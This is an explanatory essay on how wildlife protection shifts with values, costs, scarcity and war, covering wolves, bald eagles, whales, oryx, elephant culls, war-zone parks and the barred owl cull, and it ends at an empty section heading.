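As settlers moved west, they wiped out much of the wolves' wild prey, and the wolves began killing cattle and sheep. Even Theodore Roosevelt, who created dozens of wildlife refuges as president, called wolves "beasts of waste and desolation", according to High Country News' *Looking back on a century of poisoning predators*. Some bounty programmes lasted until 1965 and paid $20 to $50 per wolf, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*. Ranchers and government agents also left out poisoned carcasses, which killed eagles, ravens and bears as well as wolves.

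The federal government began its own campaign against predators in 1915. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921) reports 156,150 predators killed in the first six years. About 3,000 of them were wolves.

Wolves were no safer inside national parks. In 1915 Yellowstone's superintendent called them "a decided menace" to their prey, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Yellowstone Is Among the World's Best Places to See Wild Wolves*. The National Park Service's *History of Wolf Management* reports that people killed at least 136 wolves in the park between 1914 and 1926, partly to protect elk and deer.

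When the government listed wolves as endangered, the lower 48 states had about 1,000 in Minnesota and 40 on an island in Lake Superior, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Gray Wolf Final Delisting Determination Questions and Answers* (2020). Protecting them cost most ranchers nothing because no wolves lived nearby. Bringing wolves back was a harder test of whether values had changed, and it met more resistance. Congress even banned spending on reintroduction for a year in the early 1990s, according to Alexander's *The Gray Wolf and the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2012).

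In 1995 and 1996 biologists released 66 Canadian wolves, 31 of them in Yellowstone and the rest in central Idaho. Rangers guarded the pens where the Yellowstone wolves spent their first weeks, and staff fed them elk and bison carcasses. To placate ranchers, the government classified the animals as an "experimental population", which allowed it to set rules for when people could kill them.

By the end of 2010 the northern Rockies had 1,651 wolves, more than five times the recovery target of 300. The Fish and Wildlife Service had been trying to loosen their protection since 2003, but courts repeatedly overruled it. In 2008, for example, a judge found that the agency had not shown that wolves moved between packs often enough to avoid inbreeding. After the agency ended federal protection for wolves in Idaho and Montana in 2009, hunters killed 260 before a court restored it the next year, according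 to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times.

In April 2011, Congress passed a spending law with a clause that ordered the agency to reissue its 2009 rule and barred courts from reviewing it. Alexander calls this the first law to direct the delisting of a species. Democrats held the Senate and the presidency at the time, and Jon Tester, a Democratic senator from Montana who faced a close election, was one of the clause's main backers.

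Hunting has since become more aggressive. In 2021 Idaho and Montana passed laws meant to cut their wolf populations sharply. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Service Announces Gray Wolf Finding and National Recovery Plan* (2024) calls the methods used "at odds with modern professional wildlife management". The following winter, hunters killed 25 wolves that had strayed out of Yellowstone, about a fifth of the park's population. Wisconsin regained control of its wolves for a year after a federal delisting, and in February 2021 hunters there killed 218 in under three days, although their quota was 119.

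These hunts have not threatened the species. Wolves breed quickly, and a healthy population can usually withstand losing about a quarter of its members each year. The Missoula Current reported that seven western states had about 2,800 wolves in at least 286 packs at the end of 2022.

In August 2025 a federal judge threw out most of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to relist western wolves, but the ruling did not restore their protection (KSL, *Judge rules Fish and Wildlife broke the law*). Three months later the agency declined to write a recovery plan for the wolves that were still listed, because it considered their listing "no longer appropriate" (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Recovery Planning Exception Findings for the 44-State and Minnesota Listed Entities*, 2025).

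On 4 September 2026 President Trump ordered Interior Secretary Doug Burgum to begin removing or reducing protection for gray wolves, including the much rarer Mexican wolf, if they meet the legal criteria. Trump told ranchers in the Oval Office, "You can shoot them as of today." His agriculture secretary then pointed out that Burgum had work to do first (The Philadelphia Inquirer 2026, *Trump moves to allow ranchers and hunters to kill gray wolves*). The order set a 90-day deadline (Corbin 2026, *Trump gives feds 90 days to consider removing endangered species protections*), and Burgum's decision was still pending on 20 November (George-Griffin 2026, *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*). The House has passed a bill to delist gray wolves, but the Senate had not voted on it by September.

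The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) links the order to a national cattle herd at its smallest in 75 years, though it also attributes the decline to drought and wildfires. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) shows that wolves kill few cattle, so they can explain little of the decline. Ranchers still have a real grievance, because a small number of them bear the losses. Tina Saitone and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, estimated in 2025 that one wolf could cost ranchers between $69,000 and $162,000 a year, mostly because frightened cattle gain less weight and have fewer calves.

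Delisting wolves would matter much less in some states than in others. Oregon and Washington have their own policies against recreational wolf hunting, according to OPB's *Trump's removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026).

### Wolves in Europe

By the twentieth century people had almost exterminated wolves in western and central Europe. The Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty of 1979, and the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 gave them strict protection in most countries. Wolves returned on their own, walking from Italy into the French Alps in the early 1990s and from Poland into Germany a few years later. The law was only one reason for the recovery, since farmers were also abandoning poor land in many of these places, and deer and wild boar were multiplying. Europe's wolf population grew by 58% between 2012 and 2022, to more than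 20,000 animals, according to Mongabay's *Human-wildlife coexistence with wolves in Europe requires a holistic approach* (2026).

In 2022 Switzerland proposed weakening the wolf's protection under the Bern Convention, and the EU voted against it. That September a wolf had killed a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A year later she called wolf packs a real danger to livestock and potentially to people, and in December 2023 the Commission proposed the change that the EU had opposed. Critics suspected a personal motive, which the Commission denied.

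The convention's members approved the proposal in December 2024, and it took effect in March 2025. The European Parliament then voted by 371 to 162 to change the Habitats Directive to match, and by July 2025 the wolf had gone from "strictly protected" to "protected" in EU law. Governments may now allow wolf hunting if they keep the population in good condition, or they may keep the stricter rules.

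Farmers' organisations had asked for the change. They said fences and guard dogs are costly and often don't work on steep mountain pastures, and that finding mauled sheep is distressing. The Commission agreed that governments needed more freedom to deal with wolves where conflict was worst. Its review had found that wolves killed at least 65,500 farm animals a year in the EU, mostly sheep and goats. Only about one sheep in 1,500 was killed each year, but the damage was severe in some districts. The review found no record of a wolf killing a person in Europe in the previous 40 years.

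Many scientists objected. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a group of specialists who advise the IUCN, called the change premature because many of Europe's wolf populations had not fully recovered. It is also doubtful that hunting protects sheep, since if hunters shoot a few wolves from a pack, the survivors may keep attacking the same flocks. The Commission had given the public less than three weeks to send in data. In *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*, Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca criticise this rushed consultation and argue that politics shaped the outcome more than evidence did.

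The Commission has nevertheless kept resisting governments that want very few wolves. Sweden had about 350 in early 2025, and its government wanted to treat 170 as enough. The government has since raised that figure to 220, but Johansson's *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned the new number too in November 2026. Germany's wolf population has almost stopped growing. *Wolf monitoring* (2026), from Wild beim Wild, a Swiss group that opposes hunting, reports that the latest official monitoring found at least 1,682 wolves in 288 territories. Italy has about 3,500 wolves, and Euronews' *3.500 Wölfe, 19 Angriffe* (2026) describes a public panic there over 19 attacks.

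### Bald eagles

The bald eagle has appeared on the Great Seal of the United States since 1782, but Alaska's territorial legislature put a bounty on it in 1917 because salmon fishermen thought eagles took too many fish and fox farmers thought they took fox pups. The bounty started at 50 cents per eagle and later rose to $2. By the usual count, Alaska had paid for about 128,000 dead eagles when the bounty ended in 1953. Hunters probably killed more, because they would not have found every eagle they shot.

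In 1940, Congress made it a crime to kill eagles anywhere in the country except Alaska, which was still paying bounties for dead eagles. The ban reached the territory only when it became a state in 1959. Americans had begun to value eagles in places where the birds were rare, but Alaskans, who lived among thousands of them, still considered them pests.

The next threat was accidental. Farmers sprayed the pesticide DDT on crops, it built up in fish, and eagles that ate the fish laid eggs with shells so thin that they broke in the nest. By 1963 only 417 known nesting pairs remained in the lower 48 states. The Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972, citing harm to wildlife and a possible cancer risk to people.

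Changing values made the DDT ban possible, but so did cheap alternatives. American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, as insects developed resistance and farmers switched to other chemicals. A pesticide that farmers still depended on would have been harder to ban.

When the government took the bald eagle off the endangered species list in 2007, the lower 48 states had about 9,800 nesting pairs. Twelve years later they had more than 71,000. The 1940 law still forbids people to kill eagles without a permit, even where the birds cause trouble. In the 2010s dozens of eagles began spending the winter at White Oak Pastures, a Georgia farm that raises chickens outdoors, and killed many of the chickens. The farmer asked for federal compensation, but there was no serious campaign to let people shoot eagles again. In December 2024 Congress made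 the bald eagle the official national bird.

### Whaling

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to a 2014 count by Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko. With steam-powered boats and explosive harpoons, they could catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for sailing crews. From the 1920s, factory ships could process whole carcasses at sea. Manufacturers turned most of the oil into margarine and soap.

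The International Whaling Commission, created in 1946, at first did little to slow the killing. It set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers could fill the quota by chasing and processing fewer animals if they caught blue whales, so they kept hunting the species even as it became rare. The Antarctic blue whale population fell from roughly 239,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s. Soviet fleets also hid about 180,000 catches from the commission.

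In 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The vote looks like a victory for new values, and it followed a decade of campaigning. A recording of humpback songs became a bestseller in 1970, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, and Greenpeace began confronting whaling ships in 1975.

But most of the industry had already collapsed. Whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, but only around 15,000 a year by 1980. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling between 1963 and 1968, before the campaigns began, because whales had become scarce and vegetable oils were cheaper. Most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry to lose, and some had joined the commission only recently. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, which still hunted whales, filed objections. Japan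 later withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to exclude its fishing fleet from American waters.

Scarcity and cheap substitutes therefore explain most of the decline in whaling, but they don't explain why the moratorium has lasted. Minke whales are small, so whalers turned to them late, and hundreds of thousands remained in the Antarctic. In the 1990s the commission's scientists worked out how to set quotas that would not endanger such populations. The commission accepted their method but has never used it to allow commercial whaling, largely because countries such as Australia and Britain oppose killing whales for profit at all. Australia's last whaling station closed for economic reasons in 1978, and the government began opposing whaling the next year, after an inquiry that stressed how intelligent whales might be.

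Japan kept hunting whales under permits for scientific research until it left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019, and its ships began commercial whaling the next day. They now hunt only in Japan's own waters and no longer go to the Antarctic, so Japan killed fewer whales after leaving than before. In 2024 it launched a new factory ship and added fin whales to its quota. But demand is weak. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and eat about 2,000 tonnes now. Iceland's fin whaling company called off its 2025 season because prices in Japan were too low.

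Whales have recovered unevenly. About 25,000 humpbacks live in the western South Atlantic, up from perhaps 450 in the 1950s and close to their number before whaling. Blue whales remain at a small fraction of their former numbers worldwide. Only about 380 North Atlantic right whales survive, although an international agreement has banned hunting them since 1935. Ships and fishing ropes now kill them, and a change in attitudes to whaling doesn't prevent those deaths.

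### Measuring values

Michael Manfredo and Tara Teel of Colorado State University have led the largest surveys of how Americans think about wildlife. They measure two outlooks. People with a "domination" outlook believe that humans should manage wildlife for human benefit and that hunting is acceptable. People with a "mutualism" outlook see animals as something like extended family, deserving care and perhaps rights.

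Respondents rate 19 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An average above 4.5 on the statements for one outlook counts as high. Since the two scores are separate, a person can be high on both or on neither. The 2018 survey covered about 44,000 people in all 50 states:

| | High mutualism | Low mutualism |
|---|---|---|
| **High domination** | Pluralists, 21% | Traditionalists, 28% |
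| **Low domination** | Mutualists, 35% | Distanced, 15% |

About 56% of Americans scored high on mutualism and 49% on domination. Pluralists, who scored high on both, could plausibly support bringing wolves back and later support hunting them.

In the 19 western states surveyed in both 2004 and 2018, the share of traditionalists fell by about 6 percentage points and the share of mutualists rose by about 5. Older evidence suggests the shift began earlier. In 2014 Kelly George and colleagues repeated questions from a 1978 national survey and found that the share of Americans with a positive attitude to wolves had risen by 42%.

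Manfredo and Teel attribute the shift to rising incomes, education and city life. They argue that people who neither depend on animals for a living nor fear them as predators encounter them mainly as pets and in films, and start to think of them as having human-like minds. States with richer, better educated and more urban populations do have more mutualists, but this is only a correlation, and people may also move to places that suit their values. If the explanation is right, mutualism partly depends on prosperity.

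In a 2017 paper, Manfredo, Teel and colleagues argued that the shift in values can provoke a backlash, as people with traditional values feel they are losing control of wildlife policy. One sign is that 23 states have added a right to hunt or fish to their constitutions since 1996. Backlash is also likely where city voters make decisions that rural people have to live with. In 2020 Colorado voters approved the return of wolves by 50.9% to 49.1%. Denver and Boulder supported it, but most counties in western Colorado, where the wolves were to live, voted against it.

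### Reversal after recovery

Over the past century, values in rich countries have moved mostly towards protecting wildlife. This change has made some animals, such as Europe's cormorants, numerous enough to annoy people again. Congressman Tom Tiffany, who supports delisting wolves in Wisconsin, says that they have recovered, and that farmers are losing livestock and families are losing pets (Office of Congressman Tom Tiffany, *Tiffany Applauds White House's Action to Delist Gray Wolves*, 2026). Supporters of delisting there no longer argue that wolves are evil. Federal control over grizzly bears may loosen next, since in July 2026 the Trump administration proposed letting western states manage them while they remain listed as threatened (Stevenson, *Trump admin proposes to hand states control over grizzlies*, 2026).

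Bald eagles and humpbacks have also recovered, without a comparable reversal. Eagles kill far less livestock than wolves do, and they are a national symbol. Humpbacks live at sea, where few people have reason to resent them, though Japanese officials have argued that whales eat too many fish. A species seems most likely to lose protection if it imposes heavy costs on a small group with political influence, as wolves do on ranchers.

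Because the Endangered Species Act protects species rather than individual animals, hunting wolves after they recover is consistent with the policy that saved them. So far, the new hunts have also had a limit on how far wolf numbers can fall. Idaho's 2023 plan aims to reduce its wolves from about 1,300 to around 500, and the state would risk a federal relisting if their number fell below 150. The hunters the government hired in 1915 had no such limit and kept killing wolves until there were none left to hunt.

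## What happens to protected species in scarcity, war and political collapse

Wolves in Idaho lost protection because enough influential people wanted fewer of them. Other species have lost protection while their protectors still wanted to preserve them, because protecting them took too many resources or the protectors lost power.

### Oil and poaching in Oman

The Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, died out in the wild in 1972, when hunters shot the last few in Oman. In 1962 conservationists had caught three in southern Arabia, and London Zoo and the rulers of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia supplied six more. These nine founded a breeding herd at the Phoenix Zoo in Arizona. In 1980 Oman began releasing captive-bred oryx into its central desert, and by 1996 more than 450 lived in the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary, an unfenced reserve about the size of Belgium.

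Then private collectors, mostly from the Gulf region, began paying up to $20,000 for a live female, *Rx for Oryx* (Teller, 2009) reports. Oman had recruited its rangers from a single tribe, the Harasis, who number about 4,500. The collectors bought oryx from the neighbouring Janaba, who number about 15,000 and had no ranger jobs to lose. Only eight rangers patrolled the reserve. InforMEA's *Arabian Oryx Sanctuary (Oman)* says a visiting mission heard in May 2000 that the Sultan's special forces had helped to stop the poaching, but the herd didn't recover. By 2007 it was down to 65 animals, with about four breeding pairs (UN News' *Oman sanctuary first site to be removed from UNESCO’s World Heritage List*).

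That year a royal decree cut the sanctuary by 90%. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee first voted to keep the reserve on the World Heritage List and pleaded with Oman. When that failed, it removed the sanctuary, the first site it had ever taken off the list. *Arabian Oryx Sanctuary (Oman) (N 654)* (2007), the text of that decision, records that members also objected that Oman wanted to explore for oil and gas inside the original boundaries. A year earlier the committee had noted reports that Oman's management plan would conditionally allow drilling and mining in every part of the reserve.

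The National's *Oman chooses oil over the oryx* attributes the cut to oil exploration. Teller writes that the government reduced the reserve to a size it could guard. Both explanations may be right, but oil can't explain most of the oryx loss, because about 85% of the herd had gone before the decree. Andrew Spalton, a conservation adviser to the royal court, told Teller that Oman had chosen to leave the list, and that "the idea of free-ranging wild herds is finished."

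Oman moved nearly all its remaining oryx into a fenced enclosure of four square kilometres, where armed police guarded them. Captive breeding then increased their numbers. An Omani report to the Convention on Biological Diversity recorded about 250 at the sanctuary and another 250 at a breeding centre near Muscat, and the Oman Observer has since reported over 700 at the sanctuary.

The species no longer depended on Oman by then. In Saudi Arabia's Uruq Bani Maarid reserve, about 300 oryx were living without fences in 2009, and poachers had struck only 20 times in 14 years. The reserve's 60 rangers each covered 200 square kilometres, while each ranger in Oman had covered about 3,400. Managers also credited good relations with people living nearby for the low level of poaching. Saudi Arabia now has about 3,064 oryx in 11 populations (Hameed, 2026, *Arabian oryx upgraded to near-threatened status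 after decades of Saudi conservation*). In December 2026 the IUCN moved the species from "vulnerable" to "near threatened", with more than 1,200 mature animals in the wild (Nitnaware, 2026, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*).

### Culling for meat during drought

In 2024 southern Africa had one of its worst droughts in a century. About 1.4 million Namibians, nearly half the population, were short of food. In August the government announced that it planned to cull 723 wild animals for meat: 300 zebras, 100 blue wildebeest, 100 elands, 83 elephants, 60 buffalo, 50 impalas and 30 hippos. Hunters had already shot at least 157 animals, which yielded nearly 57 tonnes of meat.

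The government said the cull would also leave more grass and water for the surviving animals and reduce clashes between elephants and villagers. It promised to take animals only from areas that had enough of them. Critics pointed out that a general election was three months away, and suspected the ruling party of handing out meat to win rural votes. They also complained that the government had published no environmental assessment, and feared that hunger would become a regular excuse for shooting wildlife. Supporters replied that many of the animals would starve anyway and that Namibians have always eaten game.

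The cull could only have been a small part of the drought response. It would have produced a few hundred tonnes of meat, well under a kilogram for each hungry person, though it could still have helped the villages that received it.

Zimbabwe announced in September 2024 that it would kill 200 elephants to feed people in four dry districts, its first cull since 1988. Drought had killed more than 100 elephants in Hwange National Park in 2023. The environment minister said the country had more elephants than it needed. Opponents said that elephants attract tourists and that the government should find other ways to cope with drought. In 2025 Zimbabwe approved another cull in the Save Valley Conservancy, which officials said had about three times as many elephants as the land could support.

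| Planned cull | Elephants to be killed | Approximate population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia, 2024 | 83 | 21,000 | 0.4% |
| Zimbabwe, 2024 | 200 | 84,000 | 0.2% |
| Save Valley, 2025 | at least 50 | 2,550 | 2% |

A healthy elephant population can grow by around 5% a year, so culls of this size don't threaten the species. Zimbabwe killed more than 40,000 elephants in culls between the 1960s and 1988, often whole families at a time, and still had more elephants at the end of that period than at the start. These governments were organised enough to set a quota and enforce it. There was no quota when hungry people near Beijing began eating the emperor's deer in 1895.

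### When the protector falls

Père David's deer once lived in China's marshes, but by the nineteenth century the only known herd was in a walled imperial hunting park south of Beijing. The French missionary Armand David saw the deer in 1865, and European zoos obtained some over the next few decades. In 1895 a flood broke down part of the wall, and people ate many of the deer that escaped. Foreign troops who occupied the area during the Boxer uprising of 1900 killed most of the rest.

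Père David's deer survived because the Duke of Bedford had begun gathering them from European zoos. He brought 18 to his estate at Woburn, in England, and all those alive today descend from that herd. Keeping them in one place was risky, and during the First World War, when feed was scarce, the herd fell from about 90 to about 50. After the Second World War the duke's successors sent deer to other collections, and in 1985 some returned to the site of the old imperial park. China now has more than 10,000.

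The Białowieża forest held more than 700 bison when the German army captured it from Russia in 1915. Soldiers killed hundreds for meat, hides and trophies before German officials restricted the hunting. After the army withdrew at the end of the war, no government had firm control of the forest, and soldiers and poachers killed the remaining bison.

But the tsars had given bison to foreign rulers and zoos, and 54 captive animals of known ancestry were alive in the mid-1920s. The unrest after the war had also reduced a captive herd at Pless, in Silesia, from more than 70 animals to three. Breeders in several countries compiled a pedigree book so that they could exchange animals and limit inbreeding. Every European bison alive today descends from 12 of those 54 captives. Poland began releasing bison back into Białowieża in 1952, and by 2019 more than 6,000 lived in free-ranging herds across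 Europe.

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, had no such reserve herd. By the late sixteenth century the last known herd lived in the Jaktorów forest in central Poland. Only the king could hunt them, and villagers received tax relief for looking after them and feeding them hay in winter. Royal inspectors counted 38 aurochs in 1564, 24 in 1599 and four in 1602. The last one, a cow, died in 1627.

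The Polish monarchy survived those years, but the dynasty that had guarded the aurochs most closely died out in 1572, and later kings seem to have taken less interest. Villagers grazed growing numbers of cattle and horses in the forest, which left less food for the aurochs and may have exposed them to disease. The royal rules could prevent hunting, but not hunger or infection in a herd of 38. A second herd might have survived the bad years around 1600.

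The saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, had a much larger population when the state protecting it collapsed. Hunters had reduced it to a few thousand animals by the time the Soviet authorities banned hunting it after the revolution. Under Soviet management it recovered to well over a million, enough for the state to harvest it for meat. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, rural people lost their jobs, rangers lost their pay, and the border with China opened to traders who wanted saiga horn for traditional medicine. Some conservationists had recommended the horn as a substitute for rhino horn.

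Within about ten years only around 50,000 saiga remained. Only the males have horns, so poachers shot them first, and in one Russian population so few adult males were left that many females didn't breed. Kazakhstan, which has most of the world's saiga, then banned hunting, and the government and conservation groups paid for patrols. In 2015 a bacterial infection killed about 200,000 saiga, more than half of the species, in a few weeks. But females often have twins, and by 2025 Kazakhstan had about 4 million saiga. Farmers complained about lost pasture, and the government began culling the animals.

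### War and wildlife in Africa

People tend to remember disasters such as Białowieża, so a list of famous cases can't show what war usually does to wildlife. The ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle estimated its average effect across Africa in *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018), published in *Nature*. Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for counts of large plant-eating mammals, according to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018). He needed at least two counts of the same species in the same protected area between 1946 and 2010 to calculate how fast the population had grown or shrunk. For instance, a park with 1,000 buffalo in 1970 and 500 in 1990 would have lost about 3.4% of them a year.

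This gave Daskin and Pringle trends for 253 populations of 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries. They then used databases of armed conflicts to work out how often war had affected each area, and tested whether that predicted the trends better than drought, mining, corruption and other possible causes did.

The frequency of conflict predicted population trends better than any other factor tested. Populations were stable on average in peacetime. They fell in areas with as little as one year of conflict every two to five decades, and nearly all declined where conflict was most frequent. During the study period, 71% of Africa's protected areas experienced at least one war.

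The number of people killed in a conflict made no detectable difference. Daskin inferred that most of the damage came from the social and economic effects of war, which leave a country less able to fund and organise conservation. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* lists such effects, including people fleeing their homes, losing their livelihoods and trading animal products for weapons.

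The study can't fully separate war from the state weakness that often causes it. Measures of governance had no significant effect, but such measures are crude, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. The sample also covers only a small part of the continent. Axios' *Animals die from human wars* (2018) reports that the researchers checked 3,585 protected areas for conflict. They had usable animal counts for only about 3.5% of these. In a later review, *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (2022), Daskin and Pringle point out that biologists have made hundreds of counts in a few famous parks and hardly any in much of West Africa and the Congo Basin. They expect war to do more harm to mammals outside protected areas, though few data exist to test this.

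For *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues (2020) asked local hunters how common each species had been in and around Angola's Quiçama National Park before, during and after the civil war of 1975 to 2002. By the hunters' accounts, 20 of 26 species declined during the war, some by as much as 80%. All of the hunters mentioned the spread of automatic rifles, and 70% mentioned that the park had stopped paying for patrols. Memories that old are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible because the species that declined most were large animals on open savannah, where hunters could see and shoot them from a distance, while the smallest species held steady.

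The 2018 study found that war seldom wiped out a whole population, so recovery was often possible. Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park lost over 90% of its large herbivores during and after the civil war of 1977 to 1992. By the early 2000s, counts found fewer than 100 each of buffalo, hippos, wildebeest and zebras. The government and a private foundation then rebuilt the park and created jobs and schools for people nearby, and total animal numbers returned to about 80% of the pre-war level.

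The recovered wildlife has a different mix of species, however. Braga-Pereira and colleagues cite figures showing that elephants, hippos and buffalo made up 89% of the weight of large herbivores in Gorongosa before the war but only 23% in 2018. Waterbuck, a mid-sized antelope, now make up most of the weight. Several large predators disappeared from the park, and staff have had to bring in wild dogs and leopards from elsewhere.

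### When war keeps people away

War can also protect animals by making a place too dangerous for people to enter. Korea's Demilitarized Zone, a strip that soldiers have kept almost empty of people since 1953, is home to white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and other rare species. Elephants multiplied in Zimbabwe during the war of the 1970s, reportedly because even ivory poachers were afraid to go into the bush.

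In Colombia, some rebels ordered farmers to leave up to 30% of the forest standing because it hid their camps and coca fields. This military reason for protecting the forest ended after the government signed a peace agreement with the largest rebel group in 2016, and people returned and cleared land. Fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018. Even so, Daskin and Pringle conclude that the conflict reduced the country's forest overall, because other regions lost trees to ranching, mining and coca.

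They could not tell whether such exceptions are rare or under-reported. One analysis found that between 1992 and 2015, tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict as in peaceful ones. It didn't adjust for how many people lived nearby or how easily they could reach the forest, so the true effect of war may be smaller.

Mountain gorillas in the Virunga forests survived war even with people moving through their habitat. Rwanda's civil war began in 1990 and ended with the genocide of 1994, and fighters and refugees moved through the forests for years afterwards. Yet the gorilla population there grew from about 320 in 1989 to 380 in 2003. Years of close guarding and tourism before the war had given staff, governments and foreign donors strong reasons to keep protecting the gorillas. Soldiers and poachers did kill some of them, and in 2007 people linked to the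 illegal charcoal trade shot several in Congo to undermine the park, which was obstructing the trade.

### What the survivors had in common

The wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1996 and 2003 allow a comparison between parks where guards stayed and parks where they couldn't. In the Okapi Faunal Reserve, militias looted the headquarters and disarmed the guards, but conservation groups paid for some staff to keep patrolling the central part. For *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (2011), Beyers, Hart and colleagues counted elephant dung along the same forest paths before and after the war and compared the results with figures from other parks.

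| Protected area | Elephants before | Elephants after | Protection during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi reserve | 6,439 | 3,288 | Patrols in the centre |
| Garamba | 11,175 | 3,696 | Patrols mostly in the south |
| Maiko | about 6,000 | 1,000–3,000 | Almost none |
| Kahuzi-Biega, uplands | about 800 | about 20 | Authorities lost control |
| Kahuzi-Biega, lowlands | 3,720 | No sign of any | Authorities lost control |

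The numbers are rough, and the figures for Maiko are informed guesses. Guards may also have stayed where the fighting was less severe, in which case more elephants would have survived there anyway. But within the Okapi reserve, elephants were most common after the war around the headquarters and in the area the rangers had patrolled, which makes it more likely that patrols helped. Some of these elephants had probably moved there from more dangerous parts of the forest.

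Beyers and colleagues found the same two advantages in accounts of Rwanda in 1994. Parks did better if committed staff stayed and private conservation groups kept paying them. Government aid agencies tended to cut their funding when fighting broke out, just when a little money could do the most good. Staying was dangerous. More than 150 rangers have died on the job in eastern Congo since 1980.

An animal's value to hunters mattered too. In Congo's Virunga National Park, rebels killed hundreds of hippos in the mid-2000s, and Braga-Pereira and colleagues cite losses of up to 95% of the park's hippos and elephants. Hippos provide a lot of meat and have ivory teeth. Few people in the region eat gorillas, and live gorillas attract tourists. But gorillas also had far more guards, so value alone doesn't explain why they fared better.

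Animals can be in danger even when hunters have little use for them. People rarely eat leopards or wild dogs, but snares catch them and they starve when hunters kill their prey. After accounting for species' size and habitat, Braga-Pereira and colleagues found that hunters' preferences had no significant effect on a species' decline. Animals can also be in danger because people want them alive, as the oryx was.

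Keeping herds in several places helps most when they don't face the same dangers. If a war has a 30% chance of destroying any one herd, the chance of losing all three herds is 2.7% (0.3³), but only if their risks are independent. The First World War struck both Białowieża and Pless, so bison were less safe than they would have been if each herd had faced separate risks. It helped that other owners lived under different governments and didn't need anyone's permission to keep their animals.

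These owners also had to act early. European zoos had Père David's deer decades before the last herd in China died, and conservationists caught oryx ten years before hunters shot the last wild ones. But a captive group can also fail. Poachers killed the last wild northern white rhinos after protection broke down in Garamba. A few others lived in a Czech zoo, but they bred poorly, and moving four of them to Kenya in 2009 produced no calves. Only two females, Najin and Fatu, remain.

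## How protected animals are made to live

Najin and Fatu, the last two northern white rhinos, live under armed guard in Kenya. Since 2019 vets have repeatedly anaesthetised Fatu to collect her eggs, and a laboratory in Italy has fertilised some of them with thawed sperm from dead males. Scientists hope that southern white rhinos will carry the embryos. In 2021 they stopped collecting eggs from Najin, who was 32, because the procedure was risky for her and produced little. They continued to collect eggs from Fatu, although she gains nothing from the procedure.

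Most conservation programmes put the population ahead of individual animals, so managers may kill, move, sterilise or confine some of them if this helps the population or keeps it at a size people will accept.

### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

Northern spotted owls live in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. Loggers had cut down much of that forest by the time the government listed the owls as threatened in 1990. Logging on federal land then fell sharply, but the owls kept declining, partly because barred owls had arrived from the eastern United States. Barred owls spread west during the twentieth century, probably helped by settlers who planted trees on the Great Plains and suppressed fires there. Barred owls are larger than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey, live at higher densities and drive spotted owls from their territories.

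In 2021 David Wiens and colleagues reported an experiment in five areas of Washington, Oregon and California. They shot about 2,500 barred owls in some parts of each area and left the other parts alone for comparison. Spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where the researchers shot barred owls and by 12.1% a year where they didn't. At those rates, 100 spotted owls would become 98 after ten years with the shooting and about 28 without it.

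In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan to protect northern spotted owls by killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Trained shooters play recorded owl calls and fire at the barred owls that respond. Without the plan, the agency expects northern spotted owls to disappear from most of their range. It says the plan would kill less than half a percent of North America's barred owls each year and so would not endanger that species.

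Two allied groups, Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy, sued to stop the plan. Opponents argue that barred owls are native to North America and merely expanded their range, and that shooters will sometimes hit spotted owls, which look similar. They also expect new barred owls to replace the dead ones, so the killing would have to continue indefinitely. Their cost estimate of $1.35 billion is less convincing, because it multiplies the cost per owl from a single grant, about $3,000, by 450,000.

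John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to cancel the plan to shoot barred owls, but in October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against him. The timber industry also wanted to keep the plan, because federal logging plans in western Oregon assume that someone will control barred owls. Without that control, protecting the spotted owl could have delayed timber sales. The owl plan permits the shooting but doesn't pay for it, and earlier in 2025 the government had cancelled more than $1 million in grants for removing barred owls in California.

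### Moving animals and preventing births

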